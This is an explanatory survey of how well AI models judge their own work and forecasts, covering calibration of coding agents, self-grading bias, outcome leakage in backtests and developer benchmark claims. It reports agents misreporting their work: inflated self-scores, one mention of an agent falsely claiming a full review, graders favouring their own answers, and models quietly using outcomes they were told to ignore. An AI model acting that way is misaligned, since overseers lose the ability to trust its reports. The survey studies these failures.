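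### What the search for bugs changed

Another repair added one field to a list in the code of an online library catalogue. In an ordinary review, the agent saw that the new line matched its neighbours and gave the repair an 85% chance of being correct. The agent told to look for bugs followed the field further through the program, found that a later function would leave it out of the output, and put the chance at 25%. This repair also failed. Agents doing ordinary reviews mostly collected reasons to think a repair was right, but the instruction to look for bugs led them to check things that could prove it wrong. Looking for bugs took nearly twice as many steps as an ordinary review and cost 52 cents per task instead of 23.

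It improved calibration for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups estimates by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. The error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

A lower calibration error doesn't show that the search found real bugs. A model that overestimates its success by nearly 40 points will be better calibrated if it takes 12 points off every estimate, whatever it has learned about the code. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on repairs that worked and on repairs that didn't:

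| Model | Fall in confidence, successful repairs | Fall in confidence, failed repairs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction only lowered every estimate. Its searches evidently raised about as many worries about good repairs as about bad ones, so they provided no benefit beyond what simple arithmetic could. Rescaling its ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error much more than the instruction did, to 0.01. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, since their confidence fell more on failures than on successes. But Gemini had only 22 successes and Claude only 27 to compare with their failures, and neither difference was statistically significant.

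### Deciding which jobs to take

Predicting failure is most useful when failure has serious consequences. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can do this. They offered a model nine programming jobs in a row, which it could accept or decline, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a faulty one. They chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly what it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. After each job it accepted, the model learned the result, and it could still see its earlier jobs and results.

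All the models were overconfident. After failing half the jobs in a run, they still expected to succeed more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many jobs it accepted and made a profit of about zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Its greater caution helped because it already had a weak ability to tell which jobs it could do, though that ability had not improved.

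Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates. Those estimates stayed too high even though the models had an accurate record of recent failures in front of them. Feedback had also failed to correct the store managers' predictions, but the managers had had time to forget it.

Newer models are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with openly available weights, with two much smaller models on two sets of command-line tasks for agents. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while the smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. All three gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell by more. Michael and colleagues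 found the same pattern when they made a guessing task harder.

The stronger model was better calibrated here, but Barkan and colleagues did not find this pattern in every model family. On single programming tasks, overconfidence fell steadily as ability rose among the Claude models they tested, but it showed no trend among the GPT or Llama models.

### Whether judgement improves once the work is done

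Kaddour and colleagues found that models were, if anything, worse at judging their own success after finishing a task than before starting it, even though they had more information by then. AUROC fell for all three models, from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, but none of these differences was significant.

Barkan and colleagues had models estimate their chances of success after every step of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten models and settings tested distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after the first step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

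In *EmbodiedMonitor*, all eight models judged the final outcome of tasks in simulated rooms more accurately after the task than before it, which seems to contradict both studies. The models judged the outcome by listing the requirements they expected to meet or thought they had met, and a judgement counted as accurate only if the whole list was right. They usually began by predicting almost complete success, so noticing some of their failures was enough to improve the lists. Their confidence did not become a consistently better guide to which lists were right. AUROC was higher after the task for five models and lower for the other three.

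The models could also see more of the result. If the task is to put a key on a table, the final view may show the key there. Finished code doesn't show whether it will pass tests the model hasn't seen, and Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run it to find out. Judgement after the work should therefore improve most when the result is visible.

Models can misjudge their progress even when the result is visible. *EmbodiedMonitor* made some actions go wrong without announcing it. In one run, a piece of bread fell from the agent's hand before being eaten. The model took the empty hand as a sign that it had finished eating and reported progress with 88% confidence, although the bread was in plain view on the floor. In another, the agent ate an aubergine instead of bread, and the model reported progress with 96% confidence. Models were more accurate after the tasks than before, but also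 more confident, and they still generally overestimated what they had achieved.

Comparing several finished attempts is easier than judging one, and looking at the work does help with the comparison. Suvarna and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 100 tasks 32 times. Different models then scored every attempt, and the researchers checked whether the attempt each model scored highest on a task had succeeded. Picking at random would have found a successful attempt 42% of the time, and perfect judgement would have found one 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B found one 54% of the time when judging its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 found one 65% of the time when judging the same attempts. The small model could therefore recognise some of its successes, but its improvement over random picking was only 28% of the improvement perfect judgement would have made. On one task from the harder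 set, it scored 31 of its 32 attempts as successes when only one had worked.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is mainly about how well agents manage their working time, but it also reports preliminary experiments in which agents scored their own work. The agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, using a compiled copy and its documentation, and hidden tests scored the result from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. Their estimates had little relation to their real scores, and both models often gave themselves about 80 even when they had done much worse.

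In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also marked its own work too high, sometimes giving itself a mark in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually marked itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86 for two programs that scored 99.5 and 96.7.

The low marks Opus 5 gave its good programs are poor evidence that it has learned modesty or can recognise a bad program. Its real scores averaged 96.8, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. When Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the PHP programming language, both gave themselves around 70, but their real scores were 7 and 14.5.

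### Models as graders of their own answers

Researchers often use one model to grade answers from several models, sometimes including its own. If the grader gives its own answers the highest marks, it may be biased, or its answers may really be the best. Comparing its marks with those of other graders can help show which is true.

Kaddour and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on 25 tasks. These are the average chances of success that two models gave to each other's code and to their own:

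| Model estimating success | GPT-5.2-Codex's code | Gemini 3 Pro's code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

The table gives little evidence that the models favour their own code. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points above Gemini's (top row), but Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's code above its own, by 19 points, and GPT-5.2-Codex did solve more of the 100 tasks. Suppose that each estimate is the sum of the code's quality, the grader's general leniency and a bonus that graders give only to their own code. The two estimates of own code add up to 146, and the other two add up to 142. Quality and leniency contribute equally to both totals, so the 4-point difference is the sum of the two bonuses, which average 2 points. With only 25 tasks, an average bonus that small could easily be chance.

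Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, applied the same principle on a much larger scale. Eleven open-weight models answered questions about pictures in 158,400 conversations, and all eleven graded every conversation. After allowing for each model's ability and each grader's leniency, the researchers found that every model favoured itself, even though the graders had the correct answers to mark against. The average advantage was 2.6 percentage points, but the smallest and weakest model had an advantage of 12.9 points, so the other ten averaged about 1.6.

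A bonus of 12.9 points can change a ranking. When the models received the whole picture and question at once, the weakest got 41% right by the majority verdict of the eleven graders, and the next weakest got 46%. If each had graded itself with its typical bonus, the weakest would have scored higher than the next weakest.

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to mark 24 models on how honestly and safely they behaved under pressure. Claude models came first, second and fourth, so the researchers checked for favouritism by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro mark about 450 of the same transcripts. On a five-point scale, Claude Opus 4.5 rated Claude models 0.34 points above the others, GPT-5.2 rated them 0.39 points above and Gemini 3 Pro 0.35. After the researchers adjusted for how each grader used the scale, Claude Opus 4.5's remaining favouritism was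 0.01 points.

This method treats the other two graders as the measure of real quality, so it can't detect a preference that all three might share, such as a liking for Claude's style. Petrova and Burden also had people mark 50 transcripts, and their marks correlated strongly with Claude's, at 0.84. That makes a large shared error less likely, although the people and Claude often disagreed about which faults had occurred. Teja and colleagues face a similar problem, since eight of their eleven graders belong to the Qwen family. Kaddour and colleagues cite evidence that graders favour related models as well as themselves. If the Qwen models favour one another, comparing them with one another would make self-preference look smaller than it is.

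The three results are compatible if strong models favour themselves very little and weak models favour themselves more, but the studies used such different tasks that this is only a guess. Self-preference can matter when leading models are a point or two apart, but it is much too small to explain the coding models' overconfidence, which was 34 to 55 points after they had done the tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave the lowest estimate in Kaddour and colleagues' comparison, 51% for Gemini's code, and even that was more than twice the share of the 100 tasks that Gemini had solved.

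### Overstated written reports

Agents also describe their results in prose. Smyth and colleagues could tell when an agent falsely claimed to have done a full review by checking which files it had opened.

Checking a research report would take more work, because an experiment can be real and the conclusion drawn from it still too strong. Suppose an agent tries a new training method, finds a small improvement on one task and reports that the method works in general. The log would show that the agent ran the experiment, but not that the conclusion followed from it. The reader would have to go back to the measurements, because exaggerated prose cannot be corrected with a formula, as one might adjust an average estimate of 77% to 22%.

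### What rescaling and training can correct

If a model's estimates are too high in a regular way, past results can show how much to lower them. *EmbodiedMonitor* did this with the formula

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

where q is the stated confidence. The logit function turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The number b moves all the estimates up or down, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. Because a can't be negative, the formula never reverses the order of two estimates. The researchers chose a and b using four-fifths of the tasks and tested the correction on the rest.

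Calibration error fell for every model and every kind of judgement. For DeepSeek's predictions before a task, it fell from 55 percentage points to 13. The most impressive result was for Gemini's judgements of whether its latest action had made progress, where the error fell from 20 points to 0.03. But Gemini's AUROC on those judgements was only 0.53, so its confidence had barely distinguished right judgements from wrong ones before the correction. The correction moved all its estimates into a narrow band around its average accuracy. Like the forecaster who said 60% for all ten events, Gemini became well calibrated, but its confidence still gave little indication of which judgements were wrong.

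Rescaling can also fail when the model or the tasks change. A 20-point deduction learned from the marks Opus 4.8 gave itself would have made Opus 5's marks less accurate, turning an 86 for nearly perfect work into a 66. Checking whether an old correction still applies requires new results graded by someone other than the model.

Training can do more than rescaling, because it can change how a model arrives at its estimates. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model earns a reward for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. If a model has a chance q of being right and states a confidence of p, its expected reward becomes

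q − [q(1 − q) + (p − q)²] = q² − (p − q)²

The model does best by stating p = q, which makes the reward q². Since q² rises with q, the model still gains from being right more often and can't do better by giving wrong answers and admitting they are wrong. Damani and colleagues reported much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions training had not covered.

Those tests used questions rather than long agent tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest training models to recognise failure from the record of an agent's work, and point out that the difficulty is obtaining the true outcomes. Automated tests supply them for code, but other work needs expensive human grading or a substitute measure that may miss what matters. Training on the model's own grades would reward it for agreeing with its own mistakes.

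### Why these errors don't show a motive or a failing memory

The store managers had learned their rankings and later remembered them as better than they were. No model in these tests misremembered a result it had been given. When a model marked its finished work, it had the text or images in front of it and had not yet seen the score.

*AgentTime* comes closest to testing memory, because it asked agents how long a finished job had taken. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see the session's record, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time. A model has no internal clock, so its accuracy had depended on the record. Removing the evidence is different from a person forgetting it, but a written record solves both problems.

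These errors went in both directions, but a wish to look good should push them in only one. Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic three-quarters of the way through its coding tasks, and Opus 5 rated good work too low. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found that agents overestimated how long they would take in 63% to 83% of forecasts, depending on the model. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take.

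This doesn't prove that models lack anything like a motive. Training could teach a model to give answers that please its graders, and the resulting inflated estimates would look the same as those caused by misjudging the task. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to change what a model gains from a high estimate and see whether the estimate changes. The contract game partly did this, since overestimating led models to accept jobs that lost them money. Their estimates were still too high, but nothing shows that the models valued the money.

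## Models judging events whose outcome they have already read

A developer can test how well a model predicts elections by asking about next year's and waiting for the results, or by asking about last year's and scoring the answers immediately. Researchers call the second method backtesting. A model learns from text written up to a date called its training cutoff. If the election came before that date, the text probably reported who won, so a good score may reflect memory instead of foresight. This is the language model error closest to hindsight bias, because knowledge of the outcome influences an estimate that should be made without it.

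### How outcomes get into a test

Asking only about events after a model's stated training cutoff doesn't ensure that its training data left them out. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that the data contains nothing later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example from a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the researchers first told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, November 15. This could have been a lucky guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, unless the company later adds news to the instructions that accompany every conversation.

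Many forecasting systems also search the web, so testers restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date, but websites often update a page without changing its date. A search for the Japanese organisation Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January to September 2024, returned a page dated January 14 that highlighted its Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. Search results can reveal later events even when the pages are correctly dated, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with Covid-19. Testers can discard pages that mention later events, but this may overstate the model's accuracy if the original version of a discarded page would have misled it.

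The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model that has read nothing about the events. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester in 2025 could include the question only if the answer was no. One test used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and it included a question about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could have resolved so early only if the answer was yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in that test had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for similar reasons.

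Writing the questions afterwards from news reports creates a further problem, because news is mostly about things that happened. In one such set, even weak classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. The set included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. *Pitfalls* recommends keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

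Hindsight can also enter through case descriptions. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the patient descriptions in medical benchmarks with structured records of what was known when the patient arrived. Diagnosis was much easier for models from the benchmark descriptions, and deleting disease names did not close the gap. The comparison gives only an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. It also suggests that hindsight raises every model's score more than it changes their ranking.

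### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

If models could ignore outcomes on request, researchers could test them on decades of history. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. A model that did so should have done about equally well on both sets, because people had found them about equally hard. Human forecasts from the first two weeks of each question had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one.

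Without the instruction, the models seem to have averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. One table lists these as scores with the instruction, but that doesn't fit the smaller gaps reported elsewhere in the paper. The instruction removed 48% of the gap overall. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for questions about politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn the results more thoroughly.

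Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When the models reasoned in writing under the instruction, more than 98% of the texts did not mention later events, yet the models still did better on the older questions. The gap was 0.097 for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.067 for the other six, even though the first group's reasoning appeared to mention later events slightly less often.

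Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. Gemini 2.5 Pro's forecast of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024 is harder to judge. It wrote that such ceasefires are rare, mentioned 10–20% as a rough starting point and answered 4%. There was no ceasefire, but a well-informed person could have given the same answer for the same reason in January 2023, so we can't tell from it whether the model obeyed. Li and colleagues could detect these less obvious violations only by comparing scores over many questions.

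Finance researchers have found the same problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, who asked a model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. The model often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly, even when details were masked or it was told to respect a historical date. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues found that models relied on later knowledge despite explicit cutoffs in tasks that included stock prediction. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell which of the facts they know date from before the stated cutoff.

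*HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models on dated market decisions, cites a study of AI trading agents. The agents' Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell by half after the training cutoff, so the backtest from before the cutoff overstated their later performance.

### Recent knowledge and partial memories

Accuracy can also drop after the cutoff when a model hasn't read any outcomes. Models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information becomes outdated. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have read an outcome. Four of them still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts. Zhang and Stadie also proved that forecasts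 and outcomes alone can't separate memorised results from up-to-date background knowledge, however many questions there are, so some outside comparison is necessary.

Part of the advantage on older questions in Li and colleagues' results may therefore have come from news about the run-up to an event rather than from its outcome. But the models were told to ignore everything after January 2023, so using that news would also have violated the instruction.

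To isolate the effect of memorised outcomes, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same material, except that news-style articles about forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Reading one article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and reading 64 improved it by 0.063. The two copies scored about the same on questions without such articles. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth.

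A simple formula shows why faint memories matter. Suppose the model's honest forecast is p, the outcome o is 1 or 0, and memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w)p + wo

A pull of w multiplies the error by 1 − w and the squared error by (1 − w)². A pull of one half removes three quarters of the Brier penalty, and a pull of 0.3 removes 51%. With a pull of one half, the forecaster who gave ten events an 80% chance would instead give 90% to the six that happened and 40% to the four that didn't, improving the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.07. In the trained copies, the estimated pull was 0.24 after one article and 0.42 after 64, though the formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions.

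Leakage is well established, but its size in the leading models is uncertain. Background knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the training cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance at that point is better evidence of leakage than a gradual one. Zhang and Stadie found a sudden drop of 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) for GPT-5.5 when they compared its backtest with forecasts that related models had made before the events. A different comparison found no significant drop for GPT-5.5 or three other leading models, but could have missed one smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. Li and colleagues reported bigger drops, of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2, but they used quarterly averages, which may mix in the effects of stale knowledge and changing questions.

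### Human hindsight tasks given to models

Psychologists usually reveal the outcome during the experiment, and researchers can do the same with models by including the outcome in the prompt. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) gave each of 20 models 1,000 hindsight tests set in management scenarios. All 20 leaned in the same direction as people do. Their average score was 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.01 for random answers. The score is usually the difference between two answers divided by the larger one, so a shift from 40% to 60% scores 0.33.

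Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found the opposite with newer models. For 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each, the model estimated the chance of an outcome in one conversation. In another, it was told that the outcome had happened, but instructed to set this aside and predict "from the situation alone". Students given a similar instruction in Fischhoff's second experiment gave estimates that were 9.2 points too high. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all slightly too low on average. Gemini's were 1.9 points too low at its low reasoning setting and 4.0 points too low at its high one.

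The models may have overcorrected, but the instruction can't be the whole explanation. Without it, Gemini's estimates at the high setting rose by only 0.9 points, which left them about 3 points below its original forecasts. Sonnet's rose by 3.9 points. Jhang does not settle on a cause and notes that the situations came from a public collection that the models may have seen in training.

Newer models may still be prone to hindsight bias. The two experiments differed in their tasks as well as their models. Jhang also cites another 2026 study, by Matsuura and colleagues, in which seeing later data shifted models' judgements of clinical timelines in a way that resembles hindsight.

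A small average shift can also hide large errors in individual answers. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The experiment concerned race and gender rather than outcomes, but the models likewise had to answer as if they didn't know something. Asking them what they would have decided without those details partly reduced their average favouritism, but moved individual answers further from the ones they gave when the details were missing. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale.

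Christian and Mazor's solution was to let the model ask a fresh copy of itself the question without the details. People can't consult a version of themselves that never heard the news.

### Why the model's hindsight is not a faulty memory

Unlike the students in the Nixon study, who misremembered forecasts they had made, a model in a backtest made no forecast at the time. It has to guess what it would have said, like the students in Fischhoff's second experiment. If the outcome is in the prompt, researchers can find out what the model would have said by asking it in a new conversation that leaves the outcome out. This doesn't work if the outcome is in the training text, because every copy of the model has learned from that text. Researchers can train a separate model on older text alone, but Zhang and Stadie point out that a model whose training stopped before the first test event would be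 too outdated to stand in for the one being tested.

Hindsight can also be stronger in models than in people. The memory shifts in the Nixon study would improve the ten-forecast record from 0.28 to 0.15, about the same as moving each forecast a little over a quarter of the way towards the outcome. A model that has memorised a result can be completely certain of it, as Gemini was with NATO. Memorisation alone can produce this certainty, without a wish to look clever or a convincing explanation of the event.

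Forecasts made before the event avoid these problems because the outcome is not yet in any training text or web page. Nobody can select questions by how they turned out, as long as the testers keep every question they asked. For this reason, *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of American economic indicators before the official figures are released. The drawback is that some questions can take months or years to resolve. But the forecasts remain useful afterwards, as the archived ones were in Zhang and Stadie's test of GPT-5.5.

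## Developers' benchmark scores compared with outside measurements

When a company announces that its new model scored 86% on a science test, anyone with access to the model can give it the same test. Outsiders don't have to argue about loose wording, as Kurzweil's graders did, or wait years for an outcome. Even so, two comparisons of developers' scores with outside measurements reached different conclusions.

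### A gap of one point and a gap of five

Epoch AI, a research institute, checked eight scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It used each developer's strongest model among those it had also tested itself.

| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
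| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences between the reported scores and Epoch AI's measurements was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. Mistral published no result on this test, so Epoch AI used an outside evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed, which is not really a self-assessment. On average, the other seven developers reported scores 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI measured.

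Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single model's reported score had to be about 4 to 6 points off for the difference to be statistically significant. For six of the eight models, a five-point exaggeration would not have been significant. The average difference of 1.1 points is more informative because, if the errors are independent, its standard error is only about one point. That makes a typical exaggeration of five points on this test very unlikely.

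Sam Donahue, a research fellow in SPAR, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, compared 194 pairs of developers' scores and outside measurements on 15 benchmarks. The study's website, *Close, But How Close?* (2026), reports that developers' scores averaged 5.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

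If the pairs were independent, the width of that interval implies that the individual gaps had a standard deviation of about 11 points. With that much spread, outsiders probably measured a higher score than the developer did in many cases. SPAR reports that the gaps are skewed towards large overstatements, so a minority of very large ones may account for much of the average.

### How both findings could be right

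GPQA Diamond is easy to run consistently because the model only reads a question and picks one of four answers. Epoch AI tried several prompts and settings on this test with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, and reported the results in a newsletter on why scores vary. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, which was no more than the variation between runs with identical settings.

Scores can vary much more on tests of agents. Changing only the harness, the software used to run a model on a benchmark, moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 points depending on whether testers used MiniMax's own interface or a standard one.

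Differences in which tests the studies covered could therefore explain the disagreement without either study being wrong. If a third of Donahue's pairs came from tests like GPQA Diamond and had an average gap of one point, an average gap of seven points on the rest would produce the overall average of five. The study's own example fits this explanation. SPAR's *How We Built This* illustrates the method with a GPQA Diamond score that the developer reported as 83.7% and an outsider measured as 83.5%. It calls this 0.2-point gap typical of the average, although the average is 25 times as large.

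A gap can also arise because the outsider's score is too low. When Epoch AI ran open-weight models through different companies' servers, some servers cut answers short, returned nothing or refused requests during busy periods. A tester who doesn't notice these faults and rerun the affected questions will mark them wrong. The faults were more common with newer models, which outsiders most want to test quickly.

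Donahue's method for pairing the scores adds uncertainty. *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) lists three public collections of scores as sources. These collections give the same model different names, so Donahue used language models to match entries and, when the records were unclear, to check whether two scores came from the same kind of test. The project's own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards versions of models that reason at length and an arbitrary cutoff for excluding extreme gaps.

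Published records are seldom enough to resolve a disagreement between a developer's score and an outsider's, because developers rarely publish their settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results and found 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders had provided an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length, compared with 0.0% for the developers.

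Donahue's five points are therefore best read as the drop a customer might expect between an announced score and a standard outside test. They don't measure how much developers exaggerate, because differences in settings and outsiders' mistakes cause some of the drop. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that developers report GPQA Diamond scores accurately, but it covers only that test.

Neither study can cover a score that nobody else has tried to reproduce. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 sets. This count includes differences in either direction and does not adjust for chance. Unconfirmed scores from developers were most common for agent tests (15.1%), where the choice of harness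 matters most, and tests of general ability (12.5%), compared with 0.8% for safety tests.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Even an accurate benchmark score can mislead users if the released model differs from the one tested. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which other models solved about 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 the following April and measured a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

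When OpenAI announced the result, its research chief Mark Chen said that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana, meaning that the model did an unusually large amount of computing on each problem. OpenAI also tested a prerelease version, and Epoch AI changed the set of problems between the two measurements. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI replied that the company had made the released model cheaper, faster and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. Customers therefore never had access to the system that scored over 25%.

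The same thing happened on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles run by the non-profit ARC Prize. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with limited computing and 88% without the limit. The released o3 scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI confirmed that it had released a different model and did not offer the earlier level of computing. It also said it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the released one directly on the puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop each change caused.

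ARC Prize also tested the released o3 at the high setting, but the model answered only 37 of 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. It got 82% of those right. Publishing 82% as its score would have made it look almost as good as the December version, even though the puzzles it finished first were the easier ones. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30%. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard and published the details with a warning.

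Meta's Llama 4 raised a further problem, because the company tested many versions before choosing which to show. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, let a few developers test models privately without having to publish every score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Even if all 27 had been equally good, with independent errors, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average, purely by luck.

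The site also did not guarantee that the public could use the version on its leaderboard. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, which Meta denied. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Epoch AI's check of Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond had found a difference from Meta's score well within the margin of error, so an accurate score on one test does not guarantee that a developer's other scores are fair.

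Several of Singh's co-authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. The researchers acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping an unreleased model anonymous. Their main proposal is that the site should permanently publish the score of every version submitted, including the private ones. Developers could still experiment, but readers could see how many versions a developer tried to get the winning score.

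### What a better harness reveals

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize measured both. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep as it plays. The other harness, which it calls a provider adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations instead of losing the earlier parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort:

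| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

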